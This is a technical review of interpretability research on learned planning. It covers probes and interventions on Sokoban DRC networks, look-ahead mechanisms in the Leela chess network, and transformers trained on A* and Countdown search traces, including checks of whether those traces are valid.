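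Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new levels, learn from relatively few examples and improve with more time to compute. To test whether extra time helped, they made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before the first move, and the networks solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels. This result doesn't identify the algorithm, because any procedure that refines its answer by repetition, including dead-end filling, could improve in the same way.

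### Plans decoded from single squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC network and used linear probes to look for its plans. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The correct labels depend on what the network does in the rest of the level, so nobody can read them directly off the board.

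Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. It did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the board itself. Giving the probe a block of 3 × 3 squares hardly improved it, so the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some routes grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. Sometimes a route first went through a corridor that the agent could not use, and a longer route replaced it within a few ticks. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel form of bidirectional search.

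This part of their evidence is qualitative. They give examples, generally five for each pattern, from levels they designed to make the patterns visible, but they don't report how often the patterns occur. The network's small filters may explain why routes grow one square at a time, but not why some routes grow from the targets, so growth from the targets is more informative.

Other examples show limits to the search. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the decoded plan switched to it in three of five levels and kept the old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. A search that started over at every move would have found the shorter route each time.

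Over 15 extra ticks at the start of each of 1,000 levels, the decoded plans became more accurate at predicting the agent's eventual actions. Among versions of the network from different points in training, those with more accurate plans also gained more from extra ticks. This correlation is weaker evidence because many abilities improve together during training.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

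To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. The agent had to walk to a distant part of the board in one set and push a box to a target in the other. They made 25 levels of each type and produced 200 by reflecting and rotating them. Without intervention, the network takes the short route.

A probe has a learned vector for each of its possible outputs. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then finished the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

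| Layer changed | Walking route: probe vectors | Walking route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave erratic results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets. The probe vectors were much more consistent and did better in every layer. Their smallest advantage was for box routes in the first layer.

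The experiment shows that the network acts on the plan stored at these squares. It reveals less about how the network finds a plan, because the researchers marked the short route as closed at every step. A network that built its routes from memorised patterns could respond the same way as one that searched.

### A plan without a visible search

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these two claims. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They trained another DRC network and found strong evidence for plans. A probe predicted box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy.

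The interventions used difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when a trial counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without immediately trapping a box. The corresponding figures for the agent's own path were 7.1% and 20.7%.

The agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle before touching a box, although it loses points for every step. On difficult levels, the accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

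The evidence for search was much weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues did not find a value for each plan with a probe, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of nodes that A* expanded on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and compare several plans. They note that it could still be searching with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*.

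The type of probe may also have hidden alternative routes. A probe that assigns one direction to each square cannot show two routes leaving the same box, even when the hidden state contains both.

### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the same network's channels and weights directly. They identified 59 of the 96 channels in its three layers as path channels. Of these, 20 mark future box pushes in one direction, 10 mark future moves of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for targets and the next action, as well as 21 that the researchers could not label.

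A route is a chain of active squares. To represent pushing a box right twice and then down, a "right" channel is active at the first two squares and a "down" channel at the third. The network builds such chains as follows:

1. The first filters detect boxes, targets and the agent. They activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target, which gives every route a beginning and an end.
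2. Other filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy the activation to the next square. Some extend a route forward from its box and others backward from its target. The filters that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that make a turn, so the network mostly turns where it cannot go straight on.
3. Channels that mark targets and obstacles send negative signals to the path channels. These cancel the activation that would otherwise spill past a target or into a wall.
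4. If a route leads nowhere, negative activation at its far end travels back along it through the same extension kernels and erases it. Negative activation at the beginning can travel forward in the same way.
5. Where two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other. The stronger one grows and the weaker one disappears.
6. The network copies the box's route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Further channels pick out the next move at the agent's position and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it.

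The network has two sets of path channels because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it, the long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed, and then "down" moves to the short-term channel. Only the short-term channels compete, so the first box's move doesn't displace the later plan.

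### One box with two routes

In the diagram below, X is a box and T is its target. The other letters are empty squares, and the agent can always get behind the box to push it.

```
X---a---b
|       |
c       d
|       |
e---f---T
```

The box can go right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice. A simplified version of the mechanism extends each route by one square per update, and both routes are complete after one extension.

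| Stage | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting segments from the box | "Right" at X | "Down" at X |
| Starting segments from the target | "Down" at d | "Right" at f |
| Added by forward extension | "Right" at a | "Down" at c |
| Added by backward extension | "Down" at b | "Right" at e |

On the upper route, the segment from the box now leads to b, and the segment from the target covers the rest of the route. Extending the first segment forward again would put "right" at b, but there is a wall beyond b, and a negative signal cancels that move.

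At X, "right" and "down" are now both active. Suppose their activations are 0.55 and 0.60, and each update doubles a direction's activation, subtracts the other's, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| Update | "Down" at X | "Right" at X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The real weights and functions are more complicated, but the effect is similar. A small difference between the two directions grows until only one is left, and the rest of the other route then fades. In one such level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the hidden state initially contained both routes. Only the "down" route remained, because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel does. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

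Now suppose a wall at f blocks the lower route after e. This causes negative activation to spread from e to c and then to X. If it lowers "down" at X from 0.60 to 0.40, "right" is stronger after two updates and the box takes the upper route. The network has abandoned a dead end without returning, as a depth-first search would, to a stored list of untried choices.

### Tests of the mechanism

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they have accumulated should lower the solve rate more than doing the same to the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the contents of a group of channels with what the network computes from the previous board alone, starting from an empty hidden state. This removes long-term memory but keeps what the network can compute from a single board. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels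 and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

They then changed individual channels to make the agent take a different action, over a sample of 10,000 moves.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
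| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Box paths, with the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent paths, with the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are less informative about planning because those channels sit just before the output. The score for agent paths is low partly because these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the sample also included pushes.

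To test pruning, the researchers reversed the sign of negative activation on a route and checked whether the neighbouring square still lost activation. The intervention prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the ICLR 2026 slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, includes an example of a route that runs into a wall. When the negative activation was removed, the network kept planning as if the wall were not there.

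The mechanism also predicts that the network will fail on large boards, because if each extension passes on slightly less activation than it receives, a long route should fade before its two ends meet. On a 40 × 40 board, the routes died out after 10 to 15 squares. For boards larger than those in training, the researchers had to replace the output layers with a probe for the next action. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 let the routes extend further. The network had failed on zigzag corridors in boards of 16 × 16 or more, but with this change it solved them on boards up to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on a 40 × 40 board. The repair is good evidence for the extension mechanism, because knowing only that the network stores plans would not be enough to predict that it would work.

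Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on four networks trained from other random starting points. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 box and agent channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four networks had both short- and long-term channels, and all four extended routes in both directions. Most also had the weights for competition. The researchers checked channels and weights but did not repeat the interventions.

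Reading the weights gave the researchers a partial explanation, but not a complete rule like the one Earle and colleagues built into weights by hand. The extension pattern is clear when they average the filters over many channels, but most individual filters don't show it cleanly. They also can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes which route it picks.

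### Comparison with bidirectional search and value iteration

The DRC network has something in common with both textbook bidirectional search and value iteration.

| | Bidirectional BFS | Value iteration | DRC network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Start and goal | Rewards | Boxes, targets and the agent |
| Stored information | Two frontiers and the links between visited nodes | One value per state | Activation for each direction at each square, in several channels and layers |
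| Expansion | Every neighbour of the frontier | Every state in each sweep | Mostly straight ahead, with weaker turns |
| Revisiting | A visited set prevents it | Values can change at every sweep | Activations can rise, fall or disappear |
| Meeting of the two halves | An explicit test | None needed | Segments join when their activations line up |
| Choice between routes | First route found | Highest value | Competition between directions |

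An active "right" or "down" channel at a square contains the same information as the link that a BFS from the goal stores there. Unlike BFS, which keeps every link it makes, the network erases links from routes that fail or are dropped in favor of another route.

The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe has no separate frontier or visited set. The active end of a route partly serves as a frontier, because the route is extended there, but the filters also keep acting on the rest of the route. The network does not explore in all directions. If a box and a target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, their routes tend to grow towards each other. BFS has no such preference, although a search guided by a heuristic would.

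The DRC network differs most from a textbook search in what counts as a state. A textbook search of a Sokoban level treats each arrangement of all the boxes and the agent as one node. Four boxes can stand on 64 squares in 635,376 ways, and the agent can stand on any of the remaining 60, which gives about 38 million arrangements before walls rule some out. The DRC network plans a route over the 64 squares for each box separately. This makes the problem far smaller, but it also allows two boxes to have plans for the same target, which cannot happen in a search over whole arrangements. The changes of target that Bush and colleagues observed look like repairs of such conflicts.

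With one box, both BFS and value iteration choose the shortest route, and the network usually does too. Routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first and then suppresses the other. To separate speed from length, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They placed most of each route in the hidden state and left both two squares short of the target. The network picked the longer route, which arrived with stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one still two, the network picked the shorter route.

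Value iteration would not have made the first choice. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the target, the long route has a value of 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 at its start and the short one 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Further sweeps would restore these values whatever numbers the experimenter had put in. The result is weaker evidence against bidirectional BFS. If an experimenter gave BFS two unfinished routes with equal gaps, both would connect on the same step, and a version that stopped there could return the longer one. BFS never gets into such a position by itself, because it extends all its routes evenly.

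### Whether the activations are a value function

The DRC network has an output trained as a value function, which estimates the expected reward from the current board. Separately, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the activations of the network's path channels as analogous to a value function.

Activation plays the same role as the values in a tree search in two respects. It carries information about whether a route is good or bad along that route, so a wall at one end can lower the activation at the other. Its strength also determines which route the network keeps.

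The researchers' own results also count against the comparison with value iteration. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for each step, so a route with six extra pushes should be worth at least 0.6 less, yet the activations do not record a route's length. The network usually prefers short routes because the extension kernels connect them faster. Activation also flows in both directions until it settles, while value iteration passes information only from later states to earlier ones. Each layer also has its own version of the plan, stored in separate activations.

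The researchers' wording reflects this uncertainty. The full title of the 2025 paper includes the phrase "a transition model and value function", but most of its text refers to analogues. A passage presenting the network as a mesa-optimizer (a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal) refers to a "learned value function" without qualification. The conference slides have "sort of a value function".

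"Route strength" would be a safer description of the activations, since it covers the competition and the pruning without implying that they estimate reward. Retraining the network with different penalties per step could test whether they do. If so, a larger penalty should weaken long routes relative to short ones, even when an experimenter arranges for both to reach the target at the same moment.

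## Chess networks compared with tree search

Chess, unlike Sokoban, has an opponent, so a move is only as good as the position it leaves after the opponent's best reply. Chess programs therefore search a tree of moves and replies. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains how such systems learn. The network suggests moves and estimates the outcome of each new position, and the search passes these estimates back towards the first move. The number of times the search visits each first move then becomes the network's training target, so the network learns to predict the result of a search in a single pass. It plays strongly without the search, which raises the question of whether it has learned to search internally.

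### What tree search requires

A network that ran any kind of tree search in one pass would have to meet four requirements:

1. It represents positions that would arise after future moves.
2. It does this for several branches, including different replies by the opponent.
3. It evaluates the position at the end of each branch.
4. It passes these evaluations back, and they determine the first move.

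Suppose a player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The resulting positions are worth 0.9 and 0.2 to the player after A, and 0.6 and 0.5 after B. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the player, so tree search values A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, and plays B. A program that followed only the line from A to the position worth 0.9 would play A.

Leela's network can't be running a full-length Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) internally. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran Leela's training search on chess puzzles. The search typically made more than 800 visits, each guided by the results of earlier ones. The network they studied has only 15 layers, so at most it could expand a small tree with many branches in parallel.

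### Future moves stored on their squares

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the same network without its external search. The network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so the researchers guessed that the network would also store information about future moves at the squares involved.

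They selected puzzles that probably require looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a recorded best line for both sides, and kept those in which Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50% probability and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, the reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

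In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

For the patching experiment, Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the solution but the smaller network's preferences hardly changed. They then copied the hidden state of one square in one layer from the altered board to the original and measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered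 the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Attention head 12 in layer 12 appears to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this connection to zero had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. It lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. But the other weights mattered more in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, so the head may function differently in those puzzles.

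Other heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers took the piece that would make the third move and stopped the heads for that type of piece from carrying information out of the square it would land on. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The choice of first move therefore seems to depend on what the piece could do from its future square, which a representation of the future position would include.

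Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the hidden states, given the first move's landing square. After layer 12, the probe was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. They base their claim that a probe can predict the best move two turns ahead on this result. Such high accuracy is possible only because the opponent's reply is nearly forced.

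A stricter baseline would give the probe the board and the correct first move, to measure how much the probe can compute by itself. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) includes this comparison for an image generator trained to draw a chess move. Probes on the generator's hidden state predicted both the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than probes given the board and the first move.

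### Calculation or a familiar pattern

The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* compares these findings with what chess players call calculation, which means playing out moves in the mind and evaluating the resulting position. Leela could pass all of Jenner and colleagues' tests without calculating in this sense. If it had learned the knight sacrifice followed by the rook mate as one pattern, it would still store h4 and rely on it when choosing g6. The comparison with the smaller network rules out patterns simple enough for that network to recognise, but a network with 109 million parameters could have learned many more.

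In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the team had hoped to find a clear search tree but settled for something broader. Two algorithms would fit their results. The network might identify a promising checkmate and search for a first move that prepares it, or it might go through possible first moves and examine what could follow each. Jenner also said that the effects were often large but absent in some puzzles. The team had no experiment in which adding a probe's vector made Leela choose a different move, whereas Bush and colleagues used probe vectors to change a Sokoban network's plans.

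### Longer lines and different types of puzzle

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz classified puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In type 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one. In type 123, all three squares differ. The importance of the fifth move's square varied greatly between types.

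| Type | Fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | Both players move to new squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Very small |

The effect of the third move's square followed the same order, strongest in type 112, then 123, then 122. The seventh move fitted this order less well. Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances. A search would reuse its steps in this way, but so would a network that applied learned patterns of captures wherever they occurred in a line.

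The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe identified the move only slightly more accurately than one did in a network with random weights.

The type of puzzle also affected which attention heads mattered. Head 12 in layer 12 was most important for type 112 and for lines that end in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer was more active when there was no checkmate. No single head stood out for types 122 and 123. A textbook tree search applies one procedure to every position, so these differences suggest that the network uses several specialised mechanisms instead.

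The opponent's moves further complicate the comparison with tree search. Probes could find them, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when the player's moves landed on different squares. This is only weak evidence that the network ignores replies because, as Jenner and colleagues point out, hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move look worse.

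### Two lines in one pass

Cruz looked for branches by searching about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also had to be followed by a clear reply and a clear third move. Only 609 puzzles met these conditions, and none involved checkmate. Patching the third move's square on one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

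Leela therefore holds information about both lines at once, but it may not compare their outcomes. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move makes the others more probable. The puzzle groups were also small, some with as few as 36 puzzles, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

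In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the two most probable moves in a newer Leela network. They broke the network's computation down into features, only a few of which are active at any one square, and found the 100 features with the most influence on each move. On average, only 7% of the combined features were in both sets. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. The network seems to process candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. Tree search could produce this pattern before it compares branches, but so could rules of thumb that score each move separately.

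In the interview, Jenner described a more direct test, which the team tried on a few puzzles and never published. In these puzzles, either of two first moves would begin a mating attack. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers intervened on one of these moves, but not when they intervened on both. A network that takes the better of two branches would behave this way, but a few hand-picked puzzles are not enough to establish that this one does.

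### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues read out Leela's top-ranked move after every layer by skipping the later layers. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

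The look-ahead mechanism was usually active in the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches at random squares. The researchers then took the 2,068 of these puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, and cut the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square in head 12 of layer 12. The correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. So in some puzzles, look-ahead helps the network find the correct move, but the last layer then ranks another move above it.

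Most of the rejected solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they changed the hidden state near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The modified network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

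Lin and colleagues traced a similar error in a position where the newer network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and a checkmate in one move only 28.8%. Removing a feature that detects the player's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%.

The training target does not explain the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network's preference for safety was probably useful in its training positions and carried over to puzzles where it does harm. Removing that preference altogether could weaken the network's play. The last layer, which rejects many of these solutions, also raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268 in games between versions that stop at different layers. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski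 (2026) trained a related chess network further on puzzles alone. It gained more puzzle accuracy than any other version they tested but lost about 260 rating points in play.

Predicting Leela's moves from its look-ahead mechanism alone would give wrong answers on many forgotten puzzles, even if the mechanism were described correctly. Identifying an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do, because other computations can outweigh the algorithm's result.

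The forgotten puzzles also provide evidence about whether Leela uses evaluations of later positions to evaluate the starting position. Its estimate of the chance of winning averaged 21.6% at the start of these puzzles and 75.6% when the network was run on the position after the correct move. A search that tried every first move and passed back the best of these estimates would have averaged at least 75.6% at the start. Leela's estimate is instead close to 23.0%, the average of its estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability it gives that move. Nearly a quarter of the forgotten puzzles are checkmates in two, which a completed search three moves deep, counting both players' moves, would find.

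With an external search of up to 800 positions, the engine found the right move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers selected these puzzles because the network failed them, so the failures show that any internal search is unreliable, but not that Leela never searches.

### Look-ahead or tree search

| Requirement | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Future positions | Partly shown | Decoding a whole future position, and not only the moves that lead to it |
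| Several branches | Partly shown | More than two lines, and branches for different replies by the opponent |
| Evaluation of the ends | Untested | A separate value for the position at the end of each line |
| Evaluations passed back | Partly shown | Evidence that the information reaching the first move is a value |

Look-ahead along a single line should not be called tree search, whatever its depth, because it does not compare alternative lines. In the example with four final positions, this lack of comparison would lead to move A. A program that compares every line of three moves is searching a tree, even though its depth is fixed. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and say that they did not test for search in this sense.

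Looking ahead could help a network even if it never compares lines, because a promising third move could raise the score of the first, much as a chess player may notice a familiar attack and begin it at once. "Learned look-ahead" is therefore a better name than "tree search" for what researchers have found in Leela. A stronger test for tree search would be to change the value of one final position while leaving the moves intact. If Leela searches a tree, making the end of its preferred line worse should make it switch to the next-best line, and improving its position after a reply the opponent would never choose should change nothing.

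## Models trained on written search traces

Researchers can train a language model to write out its search, so that they don't have to decode it from hidden states. Each training example includes a problem and a search trace, which is a written record of the steps a known algorithm took on that problem. Researchers can compare the model's traces with the algorithm line by line, but the model may still find its answer by some method other than the search it writes out.

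### A run of A* as a sequence of words

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on traces of A*. Their traces have two kinds of entry. "Create" puts a cell on the frontier, and "close" takes it off so that the algorithm can expand it. Each entry ends with the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. Here is a run on the original nine-cell maze, with letters in place of coordinates:

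```
create A c0 c4
close  A c0 c4
create B c1 c3
create D c1 c3
close  D c1 c3
create G c2 c2
create E c2 c2
close  E c2 c2
create F c3 c1
close  F c3 c1
create I c4 c0
close  I c4 c0
plan   A D E F I
```

Every choice in this maze is a tie for A*, and this run breaks each tie by taking the newest cell. Its trace has 12 entries before the plan. A run that took the oldest cell instead would close all nine cells and have 18 entries before the plan.

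### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues trained some models to write the trace and then the path, and others to write only the path. In the first maze experiment, A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had only one correct trace. The models trained on traces reproduced it token for token on more than 90% of test mazes, even though their outputs were thousands of tokens long. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the models trained only on paths did much worse, although their outputs were about a tenth as long.

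A transformer can also close this gap without writing out a search. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 8 million parameters to fill in randomly hidden parts of the text instead of always predicting the next token. Without training on any traces, it found the shortest path in 85.5% of 30 × 30 mazes, compared with 70.2% for one of Lehnert and colleagues' trace-trained models, which had 175 million parameters.

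In Sokoban, the trace-trained models had a smaller advantage, at least in the share of the 200 test puzzles they solved.

| Training | Parameters | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* traces and solutions | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| The same, then three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

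The model in the third row is called Searchformer. To make it, Lehnert and colleagues used the trace-trained model to generate 32 traces for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest trace that led to an optimal solution if it was shorter than the original, and trained the model further on the new collection. After three rounds of this process, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A* on puzzles it solved optimally.

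Searchformer may still imitate A*, although Lehnert and colleagues conclude that it no longer does. The Sokoban traces came from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so some runs are shorter than others, as in the nine-cell maze. Training on the shortest runs could teach a model which of several tied states to expand first, and its traces would still be valid runs of A*. But the model may also have learned to leave steps out, because the researchers selected traces by length and final solution without requiring every step to follow A*'s rules.

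### Traces with mistakes and backtracking

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model on searches that go wrong. The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One way to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18. The example trace for this problem contains dozens of other combinations before the solution and includes each move to a different branch.

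The traces came from 12 strategies based on BFS and DFS, with simple estimates to decide which branches to keep. Only 57% of the 500,000 traces reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained on them still solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the same kind of model trained only on optimal solutions. Part of the difference may arise because the trace-trained model can make many attempts before it stops, while the other model makes one.

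To find out which strategy the model followed, Gandhi and colleagues counted the states its trace shared with each strategy's trace and divided by the number of states in the longer of the two. The average overlap was highest for one version of DFS, at 0.57, and lowest for one version of BFS, at 0.27. They conclude that the model doesn't predominantly use any single strategy. But a model that picked one of the 12 strategies at random for each problem and followed it exactly could also have a moderate average overlap with each. Comparing every trace with its closest strategy would distinguish such a model from one that mixes strategies within a problem.

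### Checking a trace step by step

A trace can look right even if the algorithm could not have produced it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that replays A* traces. The program keeps its own record of which cells are on the frontier and which are closed, and updates it after every entry.

In the trace above, closing F directly after D would be an error because F is not yet on the frontier. Creating H at that point would also be an error because H is not next to D. The program rejects entries that it can't parse, that refer to a wall or that close a cell twice, as well as traces that never close the goal. It then works out the path implied by the trace and compares it with the path in the model's answer.

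None of the errors on the paper's list concerns which cell to expand next, so a BFS or DFS trace in the same format would count as valid, even in a maze where A* would have expanded different cells. A valid trace is therefore a proper search, but not necessarily a run of A*.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares. A model trained and tested on loop-free mazes found a correct path in 79.9% of mazes, and 97.7% of those answers had a valid trace. For a model trained and tested on mazes that could contain loops, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. The researchers also found correct paths with invalid traces in the outputs of Lehnert and colleagues' original models.

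Another experiment trained a model on loop-free mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on easier and harder mazes.

| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct paths | Correct paths that had a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Longer traces give the model more chances to make a mistake, which explains part of the decline. If validity of 87.9% corresponds to an average length of about 2,250 tokens, a constant error rate per token would give validity of roughly 81% and 78% in the last two rows. The observed figures are much lower, so the model also became less reliable at each step once it left the range of its training data.

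Other tests also suggest that these models had not learned A* as a general procedure. The model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes solved none of the test mazes with loops, although A* needs no extra rules for loops. A model trained on loop-free mazes found only five correct paths on 100 grids with open space between start and goal. It often kept generating text until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

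The same group, with other colleagues, later ran a similar test on grade-school arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). They used synthetic problems in which each quantity depends on others, so a program can check whether every step of a solution uses the right quantities. The model was trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and it correctly answered 58.0% of problems that needed 23. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. Over half of these traces passed every check on format and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity, which doesn't change the result if the wrong and right quantities have the same value.

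### Traces swapped between problems

If a model needs a correct trace to find its answer, training on irrelevant traces should greatly reduce its accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces among the training mazes. Each example kept the correct path for its own maze, but the trace before it came from searching a different maze.

| Model and test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
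|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, loop-free | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch, with loops | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Pretrained Qwen3 8B, loop-free | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Pretrained Qwen3 8B, loop-free with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

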